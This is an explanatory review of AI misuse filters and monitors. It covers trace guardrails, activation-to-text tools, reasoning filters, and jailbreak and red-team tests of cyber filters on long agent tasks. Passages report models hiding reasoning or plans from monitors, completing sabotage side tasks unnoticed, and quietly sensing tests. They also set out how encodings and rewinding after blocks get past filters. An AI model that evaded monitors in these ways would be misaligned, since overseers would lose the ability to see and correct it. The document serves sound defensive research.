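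Error rates, which don't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless examples, also suggest that traces are harder. PolyGuard-8B, the best guardrail on prompts, missed 9.58% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best on traces, missed 13.65% and wrongly flagged 15.77%. Some weaker guardrails did badly on traces. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 86.37% on prompts to 59.63% on traces, lower than if it had flagged every trace.

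A public service could not accept a filter that stops almost one harmless trace in six. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because many of the harmless traces in *TRACE* show the model discussing a harmful request before turning it down. But it would have to be hundreds of times lower to approach the refusal rates Anthropic reports for its own filters. When attackers encoded the prompt, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on traces dropped to 38.85% and PolyGuard-8B's to 15.25%.

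The guardrails were also poor at pointing to the offending passage. Only three of the guardrail families explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues measured the word overlap between each explanation and the quoted evidence, and the best F1 score on traces was 14.88%. This measure is harsh because an explanation that correctly describes the passage in other words scores badly. Such an explanation might still help a human reviewer who has to find the problem in 3,000 tokens.

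The labels also have a weakness. Humans stepped in only when the quotations failed, so if all three labelling models missed the same problem, a guardrail that caught it would have lost points. The four guarded models are also much smaller than commercial ones. Four responses to each of 1,993 prompts would have made 7,972 sets, but the team removed those missing a trace or an answer. Some models may have hit the 6,000-token limit before they finished, in which case the team left out the longest traces, which are probably the hardest to judge.

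### Guardrails trained on traces

One remedy is to train the guardrail on traces from the start. Li and colleagues first confirmed the problem on commercial models. For example, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 44.7% on Grok-3's answers and 29.3% on its traces. The researchers attribute this to traces often ending on a safe conclusion, which causes the guardrail to misclassify what came before.

They then collected 7,000 traces from four open models and had three language models read each one sentence by sentence and label it safe, harmful or "potentially harmful", a middle level for text that hints at a method without enough detail to carry it out. The three labelling models agreed on about 4,000 traces, which the team used for ordinary fine-tuning. The team used the roughly 3,000 disputed traces in a second stage to train the guardrail to prefer the correct analysis over a wrong one. Humans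 had to settle only about 3% of the labels.

The resulting guardrail, ReasoningShield, comes in versions with one and three billion parameters and writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict. On human-labelled test traces from open models, the larger version had an F1 score of 91.8%, against 56.2% for Llama Guard 4. The team also tested older guardrails on one window of the trace at a time, so that they wouldn't overlook an earlier problem when the trace ended safely. This improved their results, but the best reached 85.3%, compared with 92.5% for ReasoningShield.

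Much of the advantage seems to come from the instructions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 76.0% on the open-model traces with Llama Guard 3's instructions and 87.8% with ReasoningShield's, which closes about three quarters of the gap without any training. With the same instructions, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three models that had labelled the training data, did slightly better than ReasoningShield on traces from commercial models. The training mostly teaches a small model to make the judgements a large one would. This is valuable for a filter that has to process everything, because the one-billion-parameter version of ReasoningShield runs ten times as fast as Qwen2.5-72B and needs 2.3 GB of memory instead of 135 GB.

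ReasoningShield also seems better at finding the harmful passage than the guardrails in *TRACE*. Human reviewers agreed that it had identified real evidence in 89.2% of 120 risky traces, and it didn't falsely report harm in any of 80 safe ones. But asking people whether an analysis is right is a much more lenient test than counting shared words, so the 89.2% can't be compared directly with the 14.88% in *TRACE*.

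ReasoningShield's F1 score was ten points lower, at 81.4%, on commercial models' traces, none of which were in its training data. Each developer's models reason in their own style, so a trace guardrail may need new training data for each developer, much as probes do. A provider can use its own traces for this, but an outside company can't if the provider hides them.

### Blocking on a trace or training against it

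A developer can use a guardrail that detects harm in a reasoning trace to stop the model or to train it. Stopping the model is relatively uncontroversial because it prevents the harm before the model answers or makes its next tool call, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

Training against the monitor can make its evidence unreliable, even though it looks like the more thorough solution. Suppose a model gets one point on a coding task if its program passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, so it scores 0.3 points on average. Cheating always passes, but the developer deducts a point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the trace. Cheating therefore scores nothing if the model writes out its plan and a full point if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, so it may teach the model to keep cheating but leave out the plan. The monitor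 would stop flagging traces whether the model had stopped cheating or only stopped writing down its plans, so the developer couldn't use it to tell which had happened.

Developers still have good reason to train traces to be as safe as the answers if users can read them. Li and colleagues cite two projects, SafeChain and STAR-1, that train models on examples of safe reasoning, but they also cite evidence that such training makes models reason less well. Training on safe examples differs from punishing whatever a monitor catches, but it too changes what the model writes without necessarily changing what it would do. A provider that hides its traces can avoid this dilemma by leaving them untrained and filtering what reaches the user, which is probably the best safety argument for hiding them.

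Keeping the two uses apart takes care. If a developer retrains a model on conversations the monitor blocked, or picks the version the monitor flags least often, the model again comes under some pressure to write innocent-looking traces.

Reasoning text can also influence training rewards by accident. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, reports that technical errors caused this in a small fraction of training episodes. The company treated this as a possible threat to monitoring and tested for damage.

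One test measured whether the model can control its reasoning on request by having it answer difficult questions while following an instruction about its trace, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can do this might also be able to leave out information a monitor needs. When the UK AI Security Institute ran this test, Mythos 5 complied 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The result depends heavily on how testers word the request, and a standard prompt had understated this ability. Another test used mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer, and Mythos 5 wrote down the route about as often as other recent Claude models.

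The institute also gave the model harmful side tasks to complete unnoticed during ordinary work. Mythos 5 could often do both the ordinary work and the side task without any written reasoning, although its attacks were then less subtle. Against a weak monitor that saw only its actions, it succeeded in over 60% of side tasks, and the monitor was little better than chance at telling sabotage from honest work. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some cases.

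The institute concluded that Mythos 5 will be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it will be harder to monitor than the recent Opus models, but judged it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. In Anthropic's own sabotage tests, Mythos 5 was worse than Mythos Preview at completing side tasks unnoticed. The institute and Anthropic used different tasks and monitors, so their disagreement may not mean much. These comparisons also can't show whether the training accident did any harm, because the models differ in many other ways.

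### Reasoning that is harder to read

A trace filter works only if the model writes out its reasoning, the filter can process the language, and the text reflects what the model does next. None of these conditions is guaranteed. Anthropic found the reasoning text of Mythos 5 "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Dense text is not necessarily deceptive, since a human expert's private notes are also hard to read, and a filter trained on such text might learn to classify it. But the people who label the training data and review the filter's alarms have to understand the text first.

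Reasoning that a model doesn't write out is a more serious problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A better trace classifier would not reverse this tendency in the two developers' newest models.

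The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that monitors relying on a model's language can never be completely sound. That is a good reason not to rely on trace monitoring alone, but a monitor that would have caught one serious break-in a day early is worth having even if it misses others.

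### Turning activations into words

A model's activations may contain information that its reasoning trace leaves out. Developers can train a probe to check the activations for a particular kind of harm. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method from Anthropic's interpretability researchers that instead describes activations in ordinary sentences. This could reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

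The method uses two models, both made from copies of the one under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives the activations $h$ at one token and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the squared difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

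A description that omits something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbaliser learns to include it. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, which nobody knows. However, the formula doesn't require readable text, and two models trained this way could in principle develop a code that people can't read. To prevent this, the team first trained both on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished systems recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after the first stage.

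The team used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. The team had no direct way to check what the model believed, but these signs were more common in test conversations than in real ones and became rarer when the team made the tests more realistic, as expected if the descriptions were right. An early version of Opus 4.6 also answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

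The descriptions also sometimes include plainly false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, although the general theme is usually right. This is a smaller problem for an investigator, who can treat a description as a lead to check by other means, than for a filter. The difference between a chemistry lesson and a weapon recipe may be the kind of detail that the verbaliser gets wrong. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so a filter could wait for repetition, though this would delay the alarm.

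The verbaliser also needs too much computation to screen all traffic the way a probe does. It is as large as the guarded model and writes a whole passage about a single token. If each passage is 100 tokens long, describing every token of an answer would take roughly 100 times as much computation as writing the answer. Such a monitor could examine samples, or cases that a less compute-intensive filter had already flagged.

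Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Developers may also need to avoid training models against these descriptions, as with written reasoning traces. If they rewarded a model for activations that produce harmless descriptions, it might learn to produce those descriptions without becoming safer.

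## Whether a filter should reason before it decides

A guardrail can itself be a reasoning model. Before it gives a verdict, it writes out what the user seems to want, which rule might apply and whether the text breaks it. ReasoningShield and the second stage of OpenAI's cascade both work this way. Written reasoning has helped language models a great deal with mathematics and programming, so researchers tried it in filters too. Writing hundreds of tokens before each verdict makes a filter slow, and researchers disagree about whether it makes the filter more accurate.

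### Training a guardrail to reason

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with four public collections of labelled conversations, totalling about 127,500 examples. The collections had verdicts but no reasoning, so the team gave GPT-4o each conversation with its correct verdict and asked it to write the reasoning steps between them. It wrote 3.6 steps on average. Because GPT-4o already had the verdict, these steps show how to justify a verdict, which may differ from how to reach one.

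The team fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to reproduce the steps and the verdict. It then looked for hard cases by having the trained models judge the same example several times, with some randomness. If some verdicts were right and others wrong, the example went into a second stage of training, which paired a right output with a wrong one and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(\text{right})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{right})} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(\text{wrong})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{wrong})}\right)\right]$$

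Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the model assigned to an output before this stage, $P_\theta$ is the probability it assigns now, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $P_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the right output, including its reasoning, becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is highest for examples the model usually got wrong.

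The largest version averaged an F1 score of 84.09% over 13 benchmarks, compared with 63.25% for Llama Guard 3 and 78.62% for GPT-4o instructed to reason. The comparison with GPT-4o is a little unfair, because GPT-4o declined to process 37% of the test items and the team counted each of those as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". To isolate the effect of reasoning, the team also trained models on the same conversations without it. At one billion parameters, the F1 score was 74.71% without reasoning and 81.01% with it. The second stage of training added only about one point.

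The eight-billion-parameter version writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 without reasoning. Liu and colleagues report a time of 36 milliseconds per query, which must be an average over many queries processed in parallel, because the model could not write 260 tokens that fast for a single query. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, measured 4.4 seconds per query for a version of the same model, which is closer to the delay a user would experience.

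### Policies read at run time

Reasoning might be more useful when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a piece of content and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. For example, a video game forum could supply a rule about discussing cheats. Llama Guard also takes a list of categories, but gpt-oss-safeguard was specifically trained to reason from rules it has not seen before. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

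The operator changes a rule by editing the text, whereas Anthropic took several weeks to retrain its biology filter. OpenAI recommends its method for new or changing harms, subtle subjects, and operators with too few examples to train a classifier.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models have decent accuracy, but no better than that of other methods. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged content under several policies at once and got every verdict right for 46.3% of the items. The ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size managed 32.5%, so the special training helped. The 46.3% figure understates accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get about the same result. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands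 of good examples can still do better, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are too slow and costly to run on everything.

In a more recent test, *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) at Reflection, which develops open-weight models, compared their own filter with several models that read the same policy at run time. Their filter scores 14 kinds of harm in one pass without generating any text. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless items.

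| Filter | Tokens written | Relative compute | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 0 | 1.0 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 1 | 2.0 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 146 | 1.5 | 40.6% | 26.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 1,758 | 3.0 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, high effort | 875 | 3.2 | 62.3% | 31.0% |
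| Qwen3.8-27B, low effort | 554 | 13.0 | 70.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest effort | 766 | 14.2 | 66.1% | 39.5% |

Reflection wrote the policy, trained its filter on it and built the test, whereas the other models saw the policy only in their instructions. The table is therefore better evidence about the value of training on a fixed policy than about reasoning in general. The best reasoning models caught slightly more than Iris did only on requests about chemical weapons (103 against 96 of 157) and cyberattacks (75 against 71 of 93). Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are in two of the categories that worry developers most.

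More reasoning helped gpt-oss-safeguard and hurt Qwen, though the low- and high-effort runs of gpt-oss-safeguard used different server software, so effort may not explain the whole difference. Shieldstral, a small model from Mistral, reads the full policy but answers with a single token, and it caught far more harmful responses than gpt-oss-safeguard did. So a filter can read its policy at run time without reasoning about it in writing. *GLiGuard* (2026) goes further with a compact classifier that takes descriptions of the labels as part of its input and returns all its verdicts in one pass. Reading a policy still takes computation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran Shieldstral ten times on every social media post, once for each kind of harm in the policy.

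### Overconfident scores

The reasoning models did particularly badly under the 5% limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, caught 87.3% of harmful requests when it could flag up to 10% of the harmless ones, but only 46.6% when the limit was 5%. After reasoning, a model's scores tend to be very close to 0 or 1. By default, DeepSeek wrongly flagged 8.6% of harmless requests. If it gives many of those requests nearly the same score as the harmful ones, an operator can't raise the threshold enough to let them through without also missing many harmful requests.

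Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple had already found this in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). They fine-tuned a Llama model on GuardReasoner's data and compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the model more accurate at the default threshold, but with false positives limited to 1%, it caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without. That 1% limit is still twenty times the refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its production filters.

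To see where the confidence came from, the team interrupted the reasoning after each token and asked the model for a verdict. In one example, a Llama model's estimate of the chance that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. The average over all false positives also rose steadily, though some of that rise is expected because a false positive is by definition a case that ended with a high score. Still, the single example shows that reasoning can lead a model to a wrong verdict.

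Reasoning sometimes raises recall at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a source document supported an answer. On one set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it to 79.2%. The reasoning model made few false alarms on these questions to begin with. The task also requires comparing two texts point by point, and written reasoning probably helps more with that than with deciding whether a message is a threat.

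### The same model without the reasoning

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) repeated the central comparison in *GuardReasoner* by training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data, once with the reasoning and once with only the verdicts, keeping everything else the same. The average F1 score was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

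This contradicts the gain of more than six points that Liu and colleagues reported. The two studies report similar scores for the model that reasons (81.01% and 81.35%) but different scores for the one that doesn't (74.71% and 81.42%). Liu and colleagues' version without reasoning scored 68.10% at recognising refusals, whereas a model they had trained on just one of the four collections scored 87.96%. The eight-billion-parameter version without reasoning also scored lower overall than the one-billion-parameter version. More data and a larger model should not lower scores that much, so something probably went wrong in training the baseline. Na's result seems more trustworthy, though the controlled comparison on Llama covers only the smallest size.

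Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that reads the whole text in one pass. It scored 82.90%, slightly above the 82.05% of the published one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, and used roughly a hundredth of the computation. With false positives limited to 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%, a gap similar to the one at Apple.

Na's explanation is that the model has decided before it starts to write. A probe on the model's internal state gave a confidence of about 0.67 that the text was harmful, both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. When Na had the model redo its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs.

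Neither measurement is conclusive. If the 0.67 is an average, it could stay flat while individual cases moved in opposite directions, and the example from Chegini and colleagues suggests that some do move. Sound reasoning would also produce a stable verdict. Someone who does the same long multiplication ten times should get the same answer each time, even without knowing it in advance. The direct comparison of the two trained models is better evidence, because it shows that removing the reasoning did not reduce performance on these benchmarks.

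### New information and useful computation

There is also a theoretical argument that reasoning can't help. Let $X$ be the conversation, $Y$ its true label and $R$ the reasoning that the filter writes. The filter produces $R$ from $X$ alone, without looking anything up, so

$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows $X$ can learn about $Y$ from $R$. It is zero because the filter's reasoning comes only from the conversation, the filter's fixed knowledge and some random choices of words.

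The equation is correct, but it describes an ideal reader who can instantly draw every conclusion that follows from $X$. For example, the digits of 8,051 determine whether it is prime, so writing out divisions adds no information. Most people still need to write something down to find that 8,051 is 83 times 97. A neural network has a similar limit because it performs a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token. Writing intermediate steps lets it perform more operations and build on earlier results. Decoding a message, or applying a policy whose exceptions have their own exceptions, might well require such steps.

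Na accepts the point and relies on measurements instead. A single weighted sum of LeanGuard's internal numbers ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one 92.6% of the time. If one pass separates most cases, extra steps can add little. About 7% of pairs are still in the wrong order, though, and reasoning may matter for those. Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, and expects reasoning to help with policies that have several steps or require looking something up.

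### Reasoning in internal states

If the benefit comes from extra computation, a filter may not have to write the steps in words. Sai and colleagues' CoLaGuard carries out six steps internally and then gives its verdict. At each step, the model receives a list of numbers as its next input where it would normally receive a word:

$$u_t = \alpha\, s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, w_{t-1}$$

Here $u_t$ is the new input, $s_{t-1}$ is the model's internal state from the previous step, and $w_{t-1}$ is a weighted average of the vectors for the words the model predicts are likely to come next. Mixing $s_{t-1}$ with $w_{t-1}$ keeps the input close to the inputs the model received when it learned language. During training, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.6.

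The team first trained the model on GuardReasoner's written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with internal ones, one at a time. The team chose six steps because about 80% of the training examples had six or fewer. A final stage removed the remaining text from the longer examples.

With eight billion parameters, CoLaGuard had an average F1 score of 83.78%, against 83.77% for the version of GuardReasoner that writes out its reasoning. CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per query, compared with 4,408 for that version of GuardReasoner. Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason, took 111 milliseconds and scored 75.55%.

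Sai and colleagues also varied the number of internal steps in the finished model. Its score rose steadily from 80.92% with no steps to 83.78% with all six. This is some evidence that the steps help, though the model was trained to use six and would probably have scored higher with none if it had been trained that way. Even with no steps, it kept about two thirds of its lead over Llama Guard 3, so most of that lead must come from something else, presumably the training.

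*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar result. Its filter reasons internally and scored higher than the written-reasoning model it learned from in six of nine settings. Nobody can read the internal steps, so reviewers lose the explanation. *RealGuard* (2026) adds a separate component that writes a short explanation on request. An explanation written afterwards may not match what the filter did, although if Na is right, the same is often true of reasoning written beforehand.

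### Small filters and stronger models

The underlying model's capability may matter more than whether it reasons. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this by comparing five specialised moderation products with six general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a benchmark called BELLS. The general models got a short instruction to answer only 1 for harmful or 0 for benign, so they wrote no reasoning.

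The benchmark has 330 harmless prompts, 330 borderline ones and 330 harmful ones, the last spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm. The team then disguised the prompts with three kinds of jailbreak: simple encodings, fictional framings and rewordings by another language model. This produced more than 5,000 further prompts. The score gives equal weight to catching harm and to avoiding false alarms:

$$\text{BELLS} = \tfrac14 D_{\text{disguised}} + \tfrac14 D_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12(1 - \text{FPR})$$

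$D$ is the share of harmful prompts the filter detects, and FPR is its false positive rate on undisguised harmless prompts. A filter that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0.5.

| System | Direct harm detected | Disguised harm detected | False positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (using GPT-3.5) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
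| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(Mariaccia and colleagues' summary table appears to have the two detection columns the wrong way round. The order here agrees with their breakdown by kind of harm.)

All six general models scored higher than all five products, although the lowest-scoring model, Mistral Large, beat NeMo by much less than the margin of error. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught almost no direct requests for harm. Both specialise in spotting jailbreaks, so this test goes beyond their purpose, but either would give an operator poor protection as a general filter. They had learned to recognise known jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings. GPT-4 had an advantage because the team had used it to help label the prompts.

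The most informative comparison is between NeMo, which gave GPT-3.5 an elaborate instruction, and GPT-4, which received the short one. In this test, both caught nearly the same share of direct harm, and more than 80% of the difference in their scores came from the stronger model, GPT-4, flagging fewer harmless requests.

These models are all old now, and small filters have improved. Iris uses about three billion parameters for each token and did better than much larger models. But its test grades requests by how clearly harmful they are, not by how well they are disguised. A gap in ability between the filter and the guarded model matters most for disguised requests, because the model may be able to decode a message that the filter can't. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Claude models could decode a cipher that a smaller one could not, so a filter that was adequate for last year's model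 may miss disguised requests that this year's model can decode. A theorem shows that, for some disguises, a filter weaker than the model can't close this gap.

A developer can build the filter from a stronger model, at a higher cost, or let the filter read the answer as well as the prompt. A probe also avoids the problem, because the guarded model has already interpreted the message. Having the guarded model judge the conversation would also remove the gap. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that, when asked, it recognised as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half, so a separate check by the same model could have stopped many of those answers.

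### Where written reasoning is worth the delay

Written reasoning is most useful when a policy is new. OpenAI often launches a model with strict rules and a lot of reasoning, then relaxes the rules as it learns what users do. Once a policy has settled, the operator can pay for large models just once, to label examples, and train a fast filter on the results. Reflection did this with Iris, using a panel of language models to label about 60,000 records. The panel agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses, so the fast filter learns some mistakes from the labels.

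There is less evidence on ambiguous cases, since no study here compares the same model with and without reasoning on difficult policy questions alone. A cascade would limit the delay from trying reasoning on these cases, because only the messages that a fast filter passes on have to wait for it. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a single model with a switch for this purpose, offering a fast mode for screening and a reasoning mode for custom policies and audits.

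Explanations are useful to human reviewers even if they don't improve the verdict. Liu and colleagues showed three annotators a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes, along with its explanations, and asked them to label the items again. The annotators found that many of the original labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the largest model's F1 score on prompts from 81.09% to 89.92%. This probably overstates the improvement, because the annotators had just read the model's explanations and checked only items where it disagreed with the label. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a reviewer should check the explanation against the policy.

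Written reasoning is hard to justify when a filter screens every message under a settled policy. It adds seconds of delay, and in tests by Na and by Chegini and colleagues, filters that used it caught less harm at the low false positive rates a public service needs.

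## Filtering long agent tasks

An agent that works for an afternoon may take hundreds of steps, and a filter has to judge them while the agent is still working. Suppose again that a user asks an agent to find and fix the security holes in a server. The agent lists the files, reads the configuration, writes a short program that makes the server crash, and studies the crash. An attacker's agent could run the same first thirty commands, then turn the crash into a way to break in instead of writing a patch.

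In a task like this, the harm comes from the order and purpose of the actions, so a filter that checks one command at a time may miss it. The context also grows with every tool result, and after a few hours one incriminating sentence may be surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of source code. Because the filter classifies every step, its errors accumulate.

The guarded model can take earlier steps into account on its own, to a limited extent. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 without filters, a simulated user requested the parts of a covert influence campaign through a series of separate technical questions. The model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that reviewers of the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, found it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation.

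### How small error rates add up

If a filter has a chance $f$ of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The same formula gives the chance of catching a harmful task, with the chance of detection per step in place of $f$. The table uses an invented detection rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.05%, which is the refusal rate Anthropic reports for its filters on production traffic.

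| Steps so far | Harmless tasks interrupted | Harmful tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 27 | 1.3% | 75% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

A filter with a false alarm rate of one in 2,000 steps interrupts almost one in ten harmless tasks of 200 steps. Repeated checks also help detection. A filter that misses 95% of harmful steps would be nearly useless in a chat, but it catches three quarters of harmful tasks by step 27. That may be too late, depending on what the agent did in the first 26 steps.

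Real errors are correlated within a task, because its steps share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a purpose. A security engineer's harmless work may look suspicious throughout, while work on a bakery's website never comes near the threshold. Suppose all the false alarms fall on 1% of tasks, where each step has a 5% chance of triggering one. The average is still 0.05% per step, but the filter now interrupts only about 1% of 200-step tasks. Users doing those tasks are almost certain to be interrupted, and trying again won't help them much.

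This clustering makes a filter less likely to catch an attack during a long task. Suppose half of all attackers have a disguise that always gets past the filter, and the other half face a 10% chance of detection at each step. The average chance per step is again 5%, but the filter has caught only 47% of the attacks by step 27 and can never catch more than half. An attacker whose disguise works at one step will keep using it at the next. Developers can't predict a filter's performance on long tasks from its error rate on single exchanges, so they have to test it on whole tasks.

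### Claude Fable 5's cyber filters

The fullest public test of this kind is of the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic described when it released the model in June 2026. Like the filters on Fable 5.1, they are a cascade of a probe and a language-model classifier. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then repeatedly added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

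Anthropic tested the filters on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. The benchmark divides the work into 16 measurable achievements, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic ran five trials per vulnerability in each of two settings, for a total of 410 episodes. The filters flagged 407 of them, after 27 turns on average.

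That is a recall of 99.3% on whole tasks. The benchmark openly instructs the model to build an exploit, so it is a little surprising that the filters needed 27 turns on average. An attacker who concealed the goal would presumably get further. The three misses also suggest that the errors cluster. If every turn had the same independent chance of being flagged, an average of 27 turns would imply a chance of about 3.7% per turn, and almost no episode would last 300 turns without a flag. The three missed episodes may have been short, or they may have contained nothing that the filters recognised.

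Anthropic does not report how much the model had achieved by turn 27. Without filters, and without being prompted to continue, the model earned an average of 10.4 of the 16 achievements and reached full control on more than half of the vulnerabilities. Twenty-seven turns is 9% of the budget. By then an agent could well have read the patch, located the flaw and triggered the crash, which are early achievements that a defender also needs. The later stages, which turn a crash into a working exploit, probably take longer. But because 27 is an average, some episodes may have set off the filter on the second turn and others on the two-hundredth.

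After a block, any notes and programs the agent has already written also stay on the user's machine, and the user can give them to another model. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, the flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which earned about half as many achievements on the same benchmark when it ran without filters. For a task such as copying a company's files to an outside server, a flag at turn 27 could come too late to prevent the harm.

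### Attempts to get past the filters

Anthropic also had people try to defeat the filters. It wrote a set of realistic attack tasks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target machine, and chose ones that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It distinguished universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cyber tasks, from task-specific ones, which unlock just one.

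The UK AI Security Institute tested the final version before release, and Anthropic quotes its interim findings. Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, and they were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 came out.

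The institute warned against comparing these times with its results for OpenAI's cyber safeguards, where it found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so the effort it spent does not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other systems. The order of its successes still fits the arithmetic, since each further step gives the filter another chance to catch the attack.

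In a public bounty run with Gray Swan, a company that organises such competitions, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind nearly the same filters as Fable 5. They had made about 100,000 attempts by June 5, and none produced a universal jailbreak. Two attempts succeeded on a single task each, and both tasks were among the simpler ones, with legitimate as well as harmful uses. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

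Anthropic estimates that the public attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours, or one attempt every 36 seconds, so few of them can have been careful attacks on a long task. The participants also could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The second restriction matters a lot. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the filter has an independent 50% chance of blocking each one. An attacker who has to start again after every block succeeds about once in a million tries, while one who can go back a single step and reword it needs about 40 requests.

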